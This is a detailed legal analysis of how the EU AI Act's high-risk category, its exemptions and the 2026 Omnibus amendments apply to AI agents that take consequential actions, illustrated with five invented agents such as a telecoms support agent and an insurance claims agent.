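# AI agents that fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category

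## The high-risk category and five agents to test against it

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, or the AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages, the last in August 2028. The Act bans a few practices, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems and disclosure rules on some others, and leaves the rest mostly unregulated. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on the field in which people use it, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing.

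The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Companies have since begun to sell and use AI agents, software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. A support agent can refund a customer, end a contract or close an account without an employee reviewing the case. Such actions can seriously affect a person, but a system is high-risk only if its use meets the Act's criteria, which for most software means appearing on a list. It is unclear how well the list fits agents that handle people's money, accounts, contracts and data, partly because the Commission's guidance on it is still a draft.

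### Agents and consequential actions

"AI agent" has no legal definition. In the question-and-answer page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, European Commission officials note that people use the term inconsistently but broadly agree that, at its core, an agent takes in input from its environment and carries out actions that may affect that environment. The officials treat agents as AI systems in the Act's ordinary sense, with no separate category, and call their thinking preliminary.

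Nannini, Smith and colleagues reach the same result in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) by working through Article 3(1), which covers machine-based systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs, including decisions, that can influence "physical or virtual environments". An agent meets every part of this definition. They say an agent differs from other AI systems because it breaks a goal into steps, uses outside software, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results.

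A shorter definition of an AI agent is enough for testing the Act. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, meaning any other software it can operate, such as a payment system or a customer database. A consequential action is an act by an agent that changes a person's money, access, contract, data or legal position. The Act has no such concept. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus, added the term "Agentic AI" to the law without defining it, in an annex of codes that show which technologies an outside assessor is competent to check.

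A refund request shows the difference between an agent and a chatbot. Suppose a customer writes to a phone company that it charged her twice in October. A chatbot replies with text that explains the refund policy and links to a form, which an employee reads the next day. An agent given the same message opens her account, pulls the October invoices, finds two charges with one reference number, checks the amount against the company's limit, instructs the payment system to return €38 and writes to tell her. Both may use the same language model, but the agent also has tools and permission to use them.

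Their errors also have different consequences. A chatbot that misstates the policy gives the customer a wrong answer, but she can still fill in the form. An agent that misreads the invoices may refuse the refund and close the case, or pay the wrong person. Nannini and colleagues point out that designs range from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that need none. A phone company could let the agent prepare the refund and have a clerk approve it, although a clerk who approves 200 refunds a day may not check each one carefully.

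### Who answers for an agent

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the 2026 changes marked. Article 3 defines the two roles that carry most of the duties. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity.

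If the phone company rents its refund agent from a software firm, the software firm is the provider and the phone company is the deployer. If the phone company builds the agent and runs it under its own name, it is both. The customer is neither, and neither is someone who uses an agent privately, because the definition of deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The agent usually runs on a general-purpose model (a large model adaptable to many tasks) developed by another firm. Nannini and colleagues stress that the Act regulates the model and the agent separately, with separate duties for each.

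### Four levels of risk and two routes to "high"

The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026. The second level is high-risk systems. The third is limited-risk systems, which carry transparency duties such as telling people that they are dealing with AI. The fourth is minimal-risk systems, on which the Act imposes almost no obligations.

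Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk category. The first, in Article 6(1), is based on product safety. Annex I lists EU laws on toys, lifts, medical devices, radio equipment, cars, aircraft and other products. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must be checked by an independent body before sale. In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component counts only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only assists users, automates a process or makes a service more efficient does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Omnibus also moved machinery into the part of Annex I where the detailed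 requirements will come from the sector's own law rather than directly from the AI Act.

Article 6(2) makes high-risk the uses in Annex III, which has eight areas:

1. Biometrics: identifying people remotely, sorting them by sensitive traits, recognising emotions.
2. Critical infrastructure: safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply.
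3. Education and vocational training: admissions, grading, exam monitoring.
4. Employment: recruitment, promotion, dismissal, some allocation of tasks, monitoring of workers.
5. Essential private and public services: eligibility for public benefits, credit scoring, risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, emergency calls and triage.
6. Law enforcement: for instance, assessing evidence or the risk that someone will reoffend.
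7. Migration, asylum and border control: for instance, examining visa applications.
8. Justice and democratic processes: helping judges apply the law, influencing how people vote.

A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it matches one of the specific uses listed under that area. A bank's credit-scoring model falls under area 5, but the program that schedules the bank's branch staff would have to match a use in area 4. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its documents and sales material. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory tasks. The Commission can add uses to Annex III by itself, but only within the eight areas.

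### What high-risk status brings

Articles 9 to 27 contain the duties that follow from the classification, in the Osborne Clarke text as amended:

| Who | Duty | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Risk management (Art. 9) | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights over the system's whole life, including risks from foreseeable misuse; test before release |
| Provider | Data governance (Art. 10) | Examine training and test data for gaps, errors and bias |
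| Provider | Documentation and instructions (Arts. 11, 13) | Give authorities enough to judge compliance, and deployers enough to use the system properly |
| Provider | Logging (Art. 12) | Build the system so that it records events automatically |
| Provider | Human oversight (Art. 14) | Enable people to monitor the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it |
| Provider | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Art. 15) | Declare accuracy levels; make the system resilient to errors and to outsiders who try to alter its behaviour |
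| Provider | Quality management, assessment and registration (Arts. 16, 17) | Complete a conformity assessment, affix the CE marking, register the system in an EU database |
| Deployer | Oversight and monitoring (Art. 26) | Follow the instructions, assign competent staff, suspend use and raise the alarm if the system presents a risk |
| Deployer | Records and notice (Art. 26) | Keep logs for at least six months; tell people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them |
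| Some deployers | Fundamental rights impact assessment (Art. 27) | Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of the credit and insurance systems in area 5 assess the effects on people before first use |

If the refund agent were high-risk, there would be a log of what it looked up and did in case a customer disputed a refusal. Somebody at the phone company would have the training and authority to reverse the refusal. The software firm would have had to test how the agent responds when a fraudster writes messages designed to trigger payouts. Companies can do all of this voluntarily, and many would want to for their own protection, but Articles 9 to 27 do not require it outside the high-risk category. Other EU laws may require parts of it.

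Deployers of high-risk systems must report "serious incidents", which Article 3 limits to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. One wrongly refused refund would almost certainly not qualify, even if the system were high-risk.

### Dates

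None of these duties applies yet. Under the original Act, they would have applied from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm briefing.

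The European Parliament and Council gave late technical standards and late national arrangements for supervision and assessment as the main reasons for the delay. The standards matter because a system that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the high-risk standards, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

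Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company could therefore launch an Annex III agent in mid-2027 and stay outside the duties as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. That is harder when the vendor replaces the underlying model every few months, but it will probably take a dispute to settle what counts as a significant change for an agent.

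### The draft guidelines

Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. It has a general part on principles and separate parts on Annex I and Annex III. The Commission states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also describes its lists of examples as incomplete and open to revision.

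The draft still matters in practice because it is written for both companies and market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that will enforce the rules. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), an article by the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, sensibly argues that authorities will start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it needs to document its reasons.

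The Commission took comments until 23 July 2026, a month longer than planned. Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, but none had appeared by early December. Anyone relying on the draft should check whether the Commission has since adopted a final text and whether it keeps the example they are using.

### Five test cases

Five invented agents, lettered A to E, show how the high-risk category applies. Two closely resemble types in the catalogue by Nannini and colleagues, which includes customer-service agents that process refunds and software agents that write, test and deploy code.

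Agent A handles customer support for a telecoms company. It reads accounts, bills and contracts, grants refunds, moves customers between plans, and cuts off lines for non-payment or suspected abuse. The company is the deployer, and a software firm is the provider. A wrong refund costs somebody a few euros, but a wrong disconnection can leave a household without internet or without the phone number to which a bank sends its security codes.

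Agent B restores access to an e-mail or social media account after the owner loses a password or a phone. It asks questions, looks at past logins and devices, may compare a face with an earlier photograph, and then resets the credentials or refuses. It can mistakenly lock out the owner or let in a thief, and a design that reduces one error tends to increase the other. The platform that runs the account is the deployer and often also the provider.

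Agent C handles claims at an insurance company. When a policyholder reports a burst pipe or sends in a hospital bill, the agent reads the policy, photographs and invoices, sets an amount, and then pays the claim, refuses it, or passes it to a fraud investigator. The kind of insurance varies by deployment, and the stakes range from a cracked phone screen to months of medical treatment.

Agent D buys things for a consumer. Its user asks for running shoes under €90 by Friday, and the agent searches the shops, compares offers, accepts a seller's terms and pays with a stored card. It acts for the individual, whereas A, B and C act for a company with power over the individual. The user is not a deployer because they are shopping privately, so the agent's provider is the main party with duties under the AI Act.

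Agent E runs a business's live IT systems. It watches for faults, restarts servers, changes configurations, resets employees' passwords and can delete stored data. The servers could run an online shop, a hospital's appointment system or an electricity supplier's control room, and the agent may never communicate with the employees and customers it affects.

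## Intended purpose, linked systems and exempt tasks

A provider determines whether its agent is high-risk under Annex III by asking, in order, whether the agent is an AI system, what its intended purpose is, whether that purpose matches a use on the list, and, if so, whether the Article 6(3) exemption applies. The provider does not need approval for its answers, but an authority can challenge them later.

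The first question, whether the software is an AI system, is rarely hard to answer for agents. The European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that some automated decision-making software falls outside the Act, because an AI system has to infer how to produce its outputs. A script that disconnects a phone line 30 days after a missed payment only applies a rule that a programmer wrote. If a language model uses the customer's history to decide whether to disconnect the line, the Act applies.

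### Why purpose decides

Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies, including the context and conditions of use. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose that a provider could expect from people or other systems. Only the intended purpose counts towards classification, but once a system is classified as high-risk, its provider also has to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse.

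Suppose a vendor sells an agent that writes up meetings. A manager asks it who contributed least over the past year and uses the answer in a pay review. If the vendor's materials describe only minutes and action points, the manager has misused the product, and the vendor's agent stays out of the high-risk category even though the vendor could have foreseen this use.

Under Article 6, classification does not depend on how autonomous an agent is, what it has permission to do or how much damage it could cause. According to the European Commission, the provider must classify a system before selling it or putting it into service, and a high-risk system must comply from that moment even if nobody has used it yet. This timing is one reason for the rule, because the provider then knows what it is selling the agent for but not how much access each customer will grant. One company might let the agent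 read invoices and another might let it pay them. If classification depended on permissions, the same product would be high-risk for some customers and not for others, and its provider would find out only after the sale.

The intended-purpose test leaves out much of what makes agents risky. A program that only scores job applicants is high-risk, while an agent that can spend a company's money and delete its files is not, unless its purpose is on the Act's high-risk list.

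### Tools that can do almost anything

A purpose test suits a product with one job, but many vendors sell agents as assistants for almost any office work. Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines deals with such tools. The European Commission would look at everything the provider publishes or signs, including contracts, usage policies and advertising. If these present a system as broadly useful and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its purpose, particularly where the system's capabilities make them feasible and foreseeable. Banning high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help if the provider's examples or sales pitch promote them. Limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

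Foreseeability therefore matters mainly for providers that leave their product's purpose open. A provider that sets clear limits can treat a foreseeable use outside them as misuse.

A logistics firm has an office agent that reads e-mail, opens files, fills in spreadsheets and books meetings. The firm receives 300 applications for a warehouse manager job and asks the agent to read the CVs and return the best 20. This use falls under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers AI for recruitment and selection and names the filtering of job applications. Who is responsible for it depends on what the agent's vendor has written and shown to customers.

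If the vendor advertises the agent for any task in any department without stating limits, the agent would be high-risk from launch under the draft guidelines, because CV screening is an obvious use. The vendor would owe the full provider duties, at least for that purpose. The result is the same if the terms of service ban recruitment but a demonstration video shows the agent ranking candidates. If the vendor describes the agent in every document as a tool for correspondence, scheduling and reporting, and tells customers not to use it for hiring or managing staff, the logistics firm has used it outside its intended purpose and the vendor's product is not high-risk.

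### When the customer becomes the provider

In that last case, all the provider's duties, from risk management to registration, would move to the logistics firm. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the obligations of a provider. The rule expressly includes general-purpose systems.

The original vendor stops being the provider of that system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, spells out what the vendor must still give the new provider: technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The vendor can now be fined for breaching this duty. But the duty disappears if the vendor has "clearly specified" that customers are not to change its system into a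 high-risk one. A careful vendor will always say so, which leaves the logistics firm to document a product whose inner workings it has never seen. In practice the firm probably cannot comply, and can then only stay within the law by no longer using the agent for hiring. Article 25(4) separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to have a written agreement on information and technical access, and it is unclear how that fits with the vendor's right to opt out.

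It is also unclear what counts as modifying the purpose. An employee who once pastes three CVs into the agent has arguably misused it without modifying its purpose. A firm that writes standing instructions for screening, connects the agent to its applications mailbox and acts on the shortlists would have a much weaker case for saying the same. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that should include examples.

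### How far authorities may look past stated intent

The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, so a provider can argue that an authority has to take its documents as they stand. Paragraph 77 of the European Commission's draft supports this. It equates "intended to be used" with the purpose defined by the provider, and concludes that a system whose purpose includes no listed use cannot be high-risk under Article 6(2). But paragraph 12 lets an authority attribute a purpose to a provider that never mentioned it.

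Part of paragraph 12 looks safe from challenge because Article 3(12) itself names sales materials and statements. An authority that compares a demonstration video with the terms of service is still relying on what the provider said. In *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026), Bollard, King and colleagues, lawyers who commented on the draft within a week, draw the practical lesson that inconsistent contracts and marketing can make a system high-risk by accident.

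The treatment of providers that say nothing about the listed uses is more doubtful. If broad marketing plus capability is enough to make a system high-risk, nearly every general-purpose assistant is high-risk until its provider excludes those uses. That fits badly with Article 25(1)(c), which assumes that some general-purpose systems are not high-risk and that a customer can turn them into high-risk ones. But under a purely literal test, a provider could avoid the high-risk category by saying as little as possible about what its product is for, and this would be easiest for providers of the most flexible agents.

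Until the Court of Justice settles the point, a vendor that relies on the literal reading is taking a risk.

### Human approval does not change the classification

Having a person approve an agent's final action, as companies often do, does not take the system out of the high-risk category, according to paragraphs 70 and 71 of the European Commission's draft. Classification depends on whether the system's purpose includes a listed use, and human approval does not change that purpose. If the office agent ranks applicants and a recruiter signs off each shortlist, the agent is still for selecting applicants. Human oversight is also a requirement for high-risk systems, so it would be odd if promising it removed a system from that category. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions are different because they depend on whether a decision is based solely on automated processing.

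One of the Commission's examples is a tool that checks job applicants' backgrounds and labels them low, medium or high risk. A caseworker formally reviews the files, but in a busy recruitment round, applicants with a bad label may be rejected before anyone reads their files. The Commission classes the tool as high-risk.

Human involvement can matter when deciding whether a system is exempt, but only as evidence of what the system does. A provider may cite the human's role to show that its system only prepares for a decision or refines a finished one, but adding an approval button to a system that evaluates people doesn't show either.

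### Linked agents count as one system

Developers often divide a job among several agents or modules. A recruitment product might use separate modules to extract text from CVs, translate them, check diplomas against a register and score candidates, with a coordinating agent that sends invitations. Taken separately, the first three modules do clerical work that the exemption might cover.

The European Commission would assess them together. Under paragraph 75, several AI systems count as a single system if they form a more complex one and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The Commission gives the example of agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions, provided those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The whole recruitment product, including its translator, is therefore high-risk. Without this rule, a provider could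 avoid the high-risk duties by splitting a decision into enough small steps.

A component can still fall outside the high-risk category if it is separable and contributes nothing to the examination of individual cases. For example, a company's general room-booking tool does not become high-risk just because the coordinating agent uses it to book rooms for interviews.

In paragraph 90, the Commission denies the exemption to a system that forms part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition that the combined system must serve a high-risk purpose. Read literally, this would deny the exemption to every component of any agentic system, even one that only converts file formats. Paragraph 75 and the passage on separable components suggest a narrower meaning, which the final version should make clear. It should also correct paragraph 90's cross-reference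 to paragraph 72, which covers a different subject.

An employer that itself connects components from several vendors may well be the provider of the combined system, because it puts that system into service under its own name. Each vendor could truthfully say that its own product only translates or only checks registers.

### The four conditions of the exemption

Article 6(3) takes a system out of the high-risk category even though its purpose matches a listed use. The system must meet at least one of four conditions. The European Commission's examples show where it draws the lines:

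| Condition | Examples that fit | What goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Converting scanned visa documents to text, filing them in fixed folders, marking exact duplicates | Labelling documents as more or less useful, scoring or ranking them, suggesting next steps |
| (b) Improving the result of a finished human activity | Polishing the language of a completed report, flagging contradictions in it | Offering a substantially different result, or changing someone's rights or economic position |
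| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing a teacher's finished grades with the same teacher's earlier ones | Deriving criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment, or replacing the human one without proper review |
| (d) A task that prepares for an assessment | Indexing, searching and linking files, pointing a caseworker to relevant law and guidance | Evaluating the individual case or recommending an outcome |

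The conditions for exemption are all meant to cover systems that do not materially influence a decision. Recital 53 of the Act explains this as having no impact on the substance of the decision, and thereby on its outcome. The Commission wants a narrow interpretation, because the exemption removes protections for fundamental rights. It also rules out a separate assessment of harm, so a system that meets a condition qualifies even if some risk remains, and a system that meets none stays high-risk even if its provider can show that it has never harmed anyone. The exemption does not apply to systems that are high-risk through the product-safety route in Article 6(1).

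Conditions (a) and (d) overlap but differ in timing. A preparatory task must come before the assessment begins, while a narrow procedural task can take place during it. Condition (c) leaves the most room for influence, since a discrepancy that the system finds may lead a person to reopen a decision. But the original human assessment must already be complete, and the reviewer must re-examine the evidence as well as the discrepancy the system flagged.

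None of the four exempt tasks covers an agent that itself takes the decision named in Annex III. The exemption can apply to agents that do the clerical work around a decision, but many of them will struggle to stay within it, because much of what an agent does is plan the next step, and suggesting the next step was enough to disqualify the visa tool.

### The profiling bar

A system that matches a listed use and profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their work performance, economic situation, health, reliability or movements. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because the European Commission looks for a prediction, assessment or judgement about the person.

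Profiling rules out the exemption even when the person profiled is not the one the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, a system compares current hiring decisions with past ones to find inconsistencies, which could fit condition (c). But it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. This is profiling, so the system is not exempt, even though it does not assess the applicants.

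This bar may apply to agents that remember earlier tasks, even if their provider did not plan for it. A scheduling agent that records that a candidate has twice asked to move an interview is storing a fact, but if it concludes that the candidate is unreliable and offers fewer slots, it has started to evaluate the person.

Profiling rules out an exemption only for systems that already match a use in Annex III. Profiling shoppers to choose which discount to offer them therefore does not by itself make an agent high-risk.

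### Agents in the workplace

Within the employment area of Annex III, point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection. Point 4(b) covers the management of people already at work, including termination and the allocation of tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. The European Commission reads both points broadly enough to include freelancers and platform workers, so a platform that ranks self-employed tradespeople for consumers falls under 4(a).

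One clear example of a high-risk system is an online tutoring platform's AI that combines student ratings, completed lessons and punctuality into a score for each tutor. If the score stays below 4 out of 5 for three consecutive weeks, the system suspends the tutor's account for a month. If the low ratings persist through another review period, it closes the account permanently. The Commission treats this as termination under 4(b) because the tutor can no longer work through the platform.

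The Commission places a food delivery platform's recommendation tool outside the high-risk use in point 4(b). The tool messages couriers about areas where high demand is expected. Couriers can ignore the messages without penalty or any effect on their access to later work, and the platform keeps no record of who followed them. If the platform began giving fewer orders to couriers who ignored the messages, it would be allocating tasks based on behaviour, and the tool would fall under 4(b). Everyday arrangements such as desk allocation are also outside 4(b), as is assigning jobs by availability, distance or a required licence.

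An interview scheduler qualifies for the exemption. It reads recruiters' calendars and candidates' preferences, proposes times, sends reminders, and arranges sign language interpretation or extra time for candidates who ask for it. Its purpose falls within recruitment, but the Commission regards the work as purely logistical and so as a narrow procedural task. Such a scheduler can easily be an agent that works in several steps and has access to calendars and e-mail, yet it is exempt, while a CV-scoring model that connects to no other software is high-risk.

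An applicant's own tools also fall outside the high-risk recruitment use. An AI system that tailors a job seeker's CV to a vacancy may well affect who gets the interview, but the employer does not control it and it is not part of the selection process.

### Agents in benefit offices

Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Examples include sickness and unemployment benefits, social housing, childcare and healthcare. Tax remission is not covered, because the European Commission does not regard it as a benefit or service as such. A private company acts on behalf of an authority if the authority has delegated the work to it or asked for its support in specific cases, but not if the company acts for itself, even to meet a legal duty.

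A system is high-risk if it analyses whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and for how much, and then makes a recommendation to a case handler. A system that only flags sickness benefit applications for a possible fraud check is also high-risk. A person decides whether there was fraud, but the flag already exposes the applicant to delay, suspension and closer scrutiny.

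A routing system that only determines which office or official should handle an application falls outside point 5(a), because it influences who makes the decision but does not evaluate eligibility. The Commission also excludes systems that assess companies' reimbursement claims, because point 5(a) protects natural persons.

Translation is the simplest exempt case. A system that translates foreign-language applications takes part in the evaluation, because the case handler could not proceed without it. The Commission still considers the translation not decisive and exempts the system under conditions (a) and (d). This assumes the translation is accurate. A mistranslated date or diagnosis could decide a case, possibly without the applicant ever learning why.

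Whether a chatbot is exempt depends on whether it is used to find facts or to make legal judgements. If a case handler asks for an applicant's age and the chatbot finds it in the file, the exemption applies as long as the handler reviews the information. If the handler asks how the law applies to the applicant and relies on the reply, the system is high-risk, even though the handler makes the final decision.

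Summarisation tools are harder to classify. The Commission would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for decisions on healthcare benefits, provided the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The exemption therefore depends on the handler's review, which the provider cannot control. A handler who reads every report saves little time by using the summary, while one who relies on the summary can miss information that would change the outcome. The example is also hard to reconcile with the principle that human involvement does not determine the classification. A benefits office that buys such a tool should probably assume that it becomes high-risk in practice once staff stop opening the reports, regardless of how the provider has classified it.

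An intake agent that translated the application, summarised the reports and drafted a decision would lose the exemption for all three steps, because its combined outputs would influence the result.

### Registration and checks

A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its assessment before the system reaches the market. The European Commission expects the document to state the system's intended purpose, the listed use it matches, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in the EU's public database. After that, neither the provider nor its customers have to meet the high-risk obligations for the system.

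The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement. The European Union kept it in the final AI Omnibus, calling it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but providers will no longer have to submit a short summary of the grounds for the exemption or a list of the member states where the system is available. The public will therefore see which condition a provider relies on but not its reasoning. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

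Article 80 lets market surveillance authorities challenge the provider's conclusion. An authority evaluates the classification if it has sufficient reason to think that an exempted system is high-risk. According to *Article 80*, a summary on the European Commission's AI Act help site, if the system is high-risk, the authority requires the provider to correct the problem, informs the Commission and other member states if the system is in use beyond the authority's territory, and can take provisional measures if the provider does not comply. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the duties faces a fine. The article already applies, but authorities will have nothing to enforce under it until the Annex III rules start in December 2027.

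The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, will be the authority for many agents. Under the Omnibus, it has exclusive competence over most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This would usually include an office agent sold by a large model developer. A national authority that suspects misclassification can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

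The duties to document and register apply only to systems that match a use listed in Annex III and then qualify for the exemption. A provider that concludes that its agent matches no listed use has neither duty. The database will therefore include interview schedulers and form translators, but it need not include an agent with authority to move customers' money. Article 80 also fits such an agent poorly, because it concerns systems that the provider has exempted under Article 6(3). The Commission says that authorities also supervise the provider's assessment of intended purpose, but they can do so only if they know the agent exists.

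## Customer-support agents and essential private services

The fifth area of Annex III concerns "access to and enjoyment of" essential public and private services. Agent A, the telecoms support agent, can end a household's internet access in seconds, and agent C, the claims agent, can refuse to pay for months of medical treatment. The uses listed under this heading include neither disconnecting a customer nor refusing an insurance claim, although the heading itself seems to fit both.

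### What counts as essential

An essential private service is a private service that people need to take a full part in society. The Act does not formally define the term, but its explanatory Recital 58 gives housing, electricity, telecommunications and access to financial resources as examples. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission suggests that health and long-term care, gas, water and transport may also qualify. The test is whether exclusion from the service would have a comparable effect on a person's life, health, livelihood and participation in society.

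Among financial services, the Commission treats bank accounts, payment services, ordinary loans, mortgages and higher credit limits as essential, but not share purchases, margin trading (buying securities with borrowed money), premium credit cards or holiday loans. Private health insurance is essential even in countries where everyone has public health care.

A phone contract is therefore an essential private service, and a video streaming subscription almost certainly isn't. For most agents, this distinction doesn't affect classification. Area 5 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists four uses, of which a private firm dealing with its own customers mainly has to consider two: assessing people's creditworthiness (5(b)), and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance (5(c)). The list does not include refusing, suspending or ending an essential private service. The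 law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026) points out that the broad definition explains why the area deserves attention but does not by itself make any system high-risk.

In the draft, the concept of essential services only removes systems from the high-risk list. Point 5(b) as written covers every evaluation of a person's creditworthiness except fraud detection. The Commission adds that a system is not high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness only for non-essential services, a limit that seems to come from the heading of point 5. A program that scores applicants for holiday loans is therefore not high-risk. But a program that disconnects phone lines does not become high-risk just because phone lines are essential.

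The provider has to show the authority that its system is meant only for non-essential services. A provider that sells the same support agent to both phone companies and streaming services cannot show that, so if the agent assesses creditworthiness, it is high-risk for the provider whichever customer buys it.

Point 5(d) matters little for customer support. It covers systems that sort emergency calls by urgency or dispatch police, firefighters and ambulances, and the Commission extends it to text messages and to chatbots that triage people who contact emergency mental health services. An emergency communication goes to an official answering point, so a phone company's support line is outside 5(d) even if a caller reports a fire. Point 5(d) also does not protect a household's ability to make emergency calls.

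### Judging whether a customer will pay

Point 5(b) can apply outside banking. The Commission defines creditworthiness as a person's "ability and willingness" to meet contractual obligations to pay for credit or for services, and says that companies in other sectors may also evaluate it. A phone company that bills customers after a month of calls relies on them to pay, so agent A can come under 5(b) even if it never deals with loans. Whether it does depends on how it reaches its decisions.

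When agent A refuses a refund, it decides whether the company owes the customer money. The customer's ability to pay is irrelevant, so 5(b) does not apply, and no other point on the list fits, however large the refund is. This does not change if the agent is more generous to customers who spend more. The Commission leaves customer classification for marketing or tailored information outside 5(b) as long as it is not used in assessing creditworthiness, and the same reasoning should cover goodwill payments.

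Moving a customer from a 10-gigabyte to a 50-gigabyte monthly data plan is not a listed high-risk use. It becomes one if the new plan includes a handset that she pays for over 24 months and the agent assesses whether she can afford it. The Commission excludes a system that only calculates prices, even if it uses a credit score produced by someone else, but includes a system that assesses creditworthiness and sets the price in one process.

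Many companies would have the agent fetch a score from a credit agency. The agency's scoring system is high-risk, even though another company makes the decision. It is less clear whether an agent that refuses every applicant with a score below 500 is also high-risk. In a passage on banks, the Commission treats two systems as separate when one uses the other's output, and classifies only the one that scores people as high-risk. But its rule on linked agents could lead to the opposite result, and it leaves the boundaries between systems to be assessed case by case. An agent that uses a finished score bought from an independent agency is probably a separate system from the agency's, while a scoring module that a vendor sells as part of its support agent probably belongs to the same system as the agent.

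**Disconnections.** A phone company's agent is probably not high-risk if it disconnects every customer whose bill is 45 days overdue after two unanswered reminders. It checks only dates and payments, not whether the customer can or will pay. Suppose a second company's agent uses each customer's payment history, income bracket and earlier promises to disconnect those it predicts won't pay and give the others two more weeks. That agent evaluates ability and willingness to pay, which fits the Commission's definition.

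The second agent is probably high-risk, although the company has two arguments against this. The first is that the Commission excludes systems that monitor credit exposure after a lender has granted credit, including those that look for early signs of default. But that example covers only monitoring for internal prudential purposes, meaning the lender's own financial soundness, and disconnecting a customer goes well beyond monitoring. The second is that 5(b) concerns whether to accept a new customer. This is weak because the area's heading mentions enjoyment of a service as well as access to it, and a disconnected customer has lost both. A court could still read creditworthiness more narrowly, since the definition comes from the draft and the Commission gives no example about disconnection.

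A company that uses a language model can easily cross this line by accident. A phone company might instruct its agent to "disconnect after 45 days unless the customer has a good reason and seems likely to pay." If a customer explains that she changed jobs and will receive her salary on Friday, the agent has to decide whether to believe her, which means evaluating her willingness to pay. Evaluating creditworthiness is enough to cross the line, even if the agent doesn't produce a score. If the vendor supplies the instruction as part of the product, the vendor's system is high-risk. If the phone company adds it although the vendor has excluded such uses, the phone company may have become the provider.

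**Payment plans.** An agent that lets everyone who owes less than €300 pay in three instalments applies a fixed rule. An agent that asks about income and rent, then sets instalments the customer can manage, assesses her ability to pay and probably comes under 5(b). The agent that better accommodates customers would therefore carry heavier duties, which gives companies a reason to prefer a fixed rule. The distinction has some logic, because lawmakers cite discrimination as their concern in the recital, and an agent that weighs personal circumstances has more opportunities to discriminate than one that compares a debt with a threshold.

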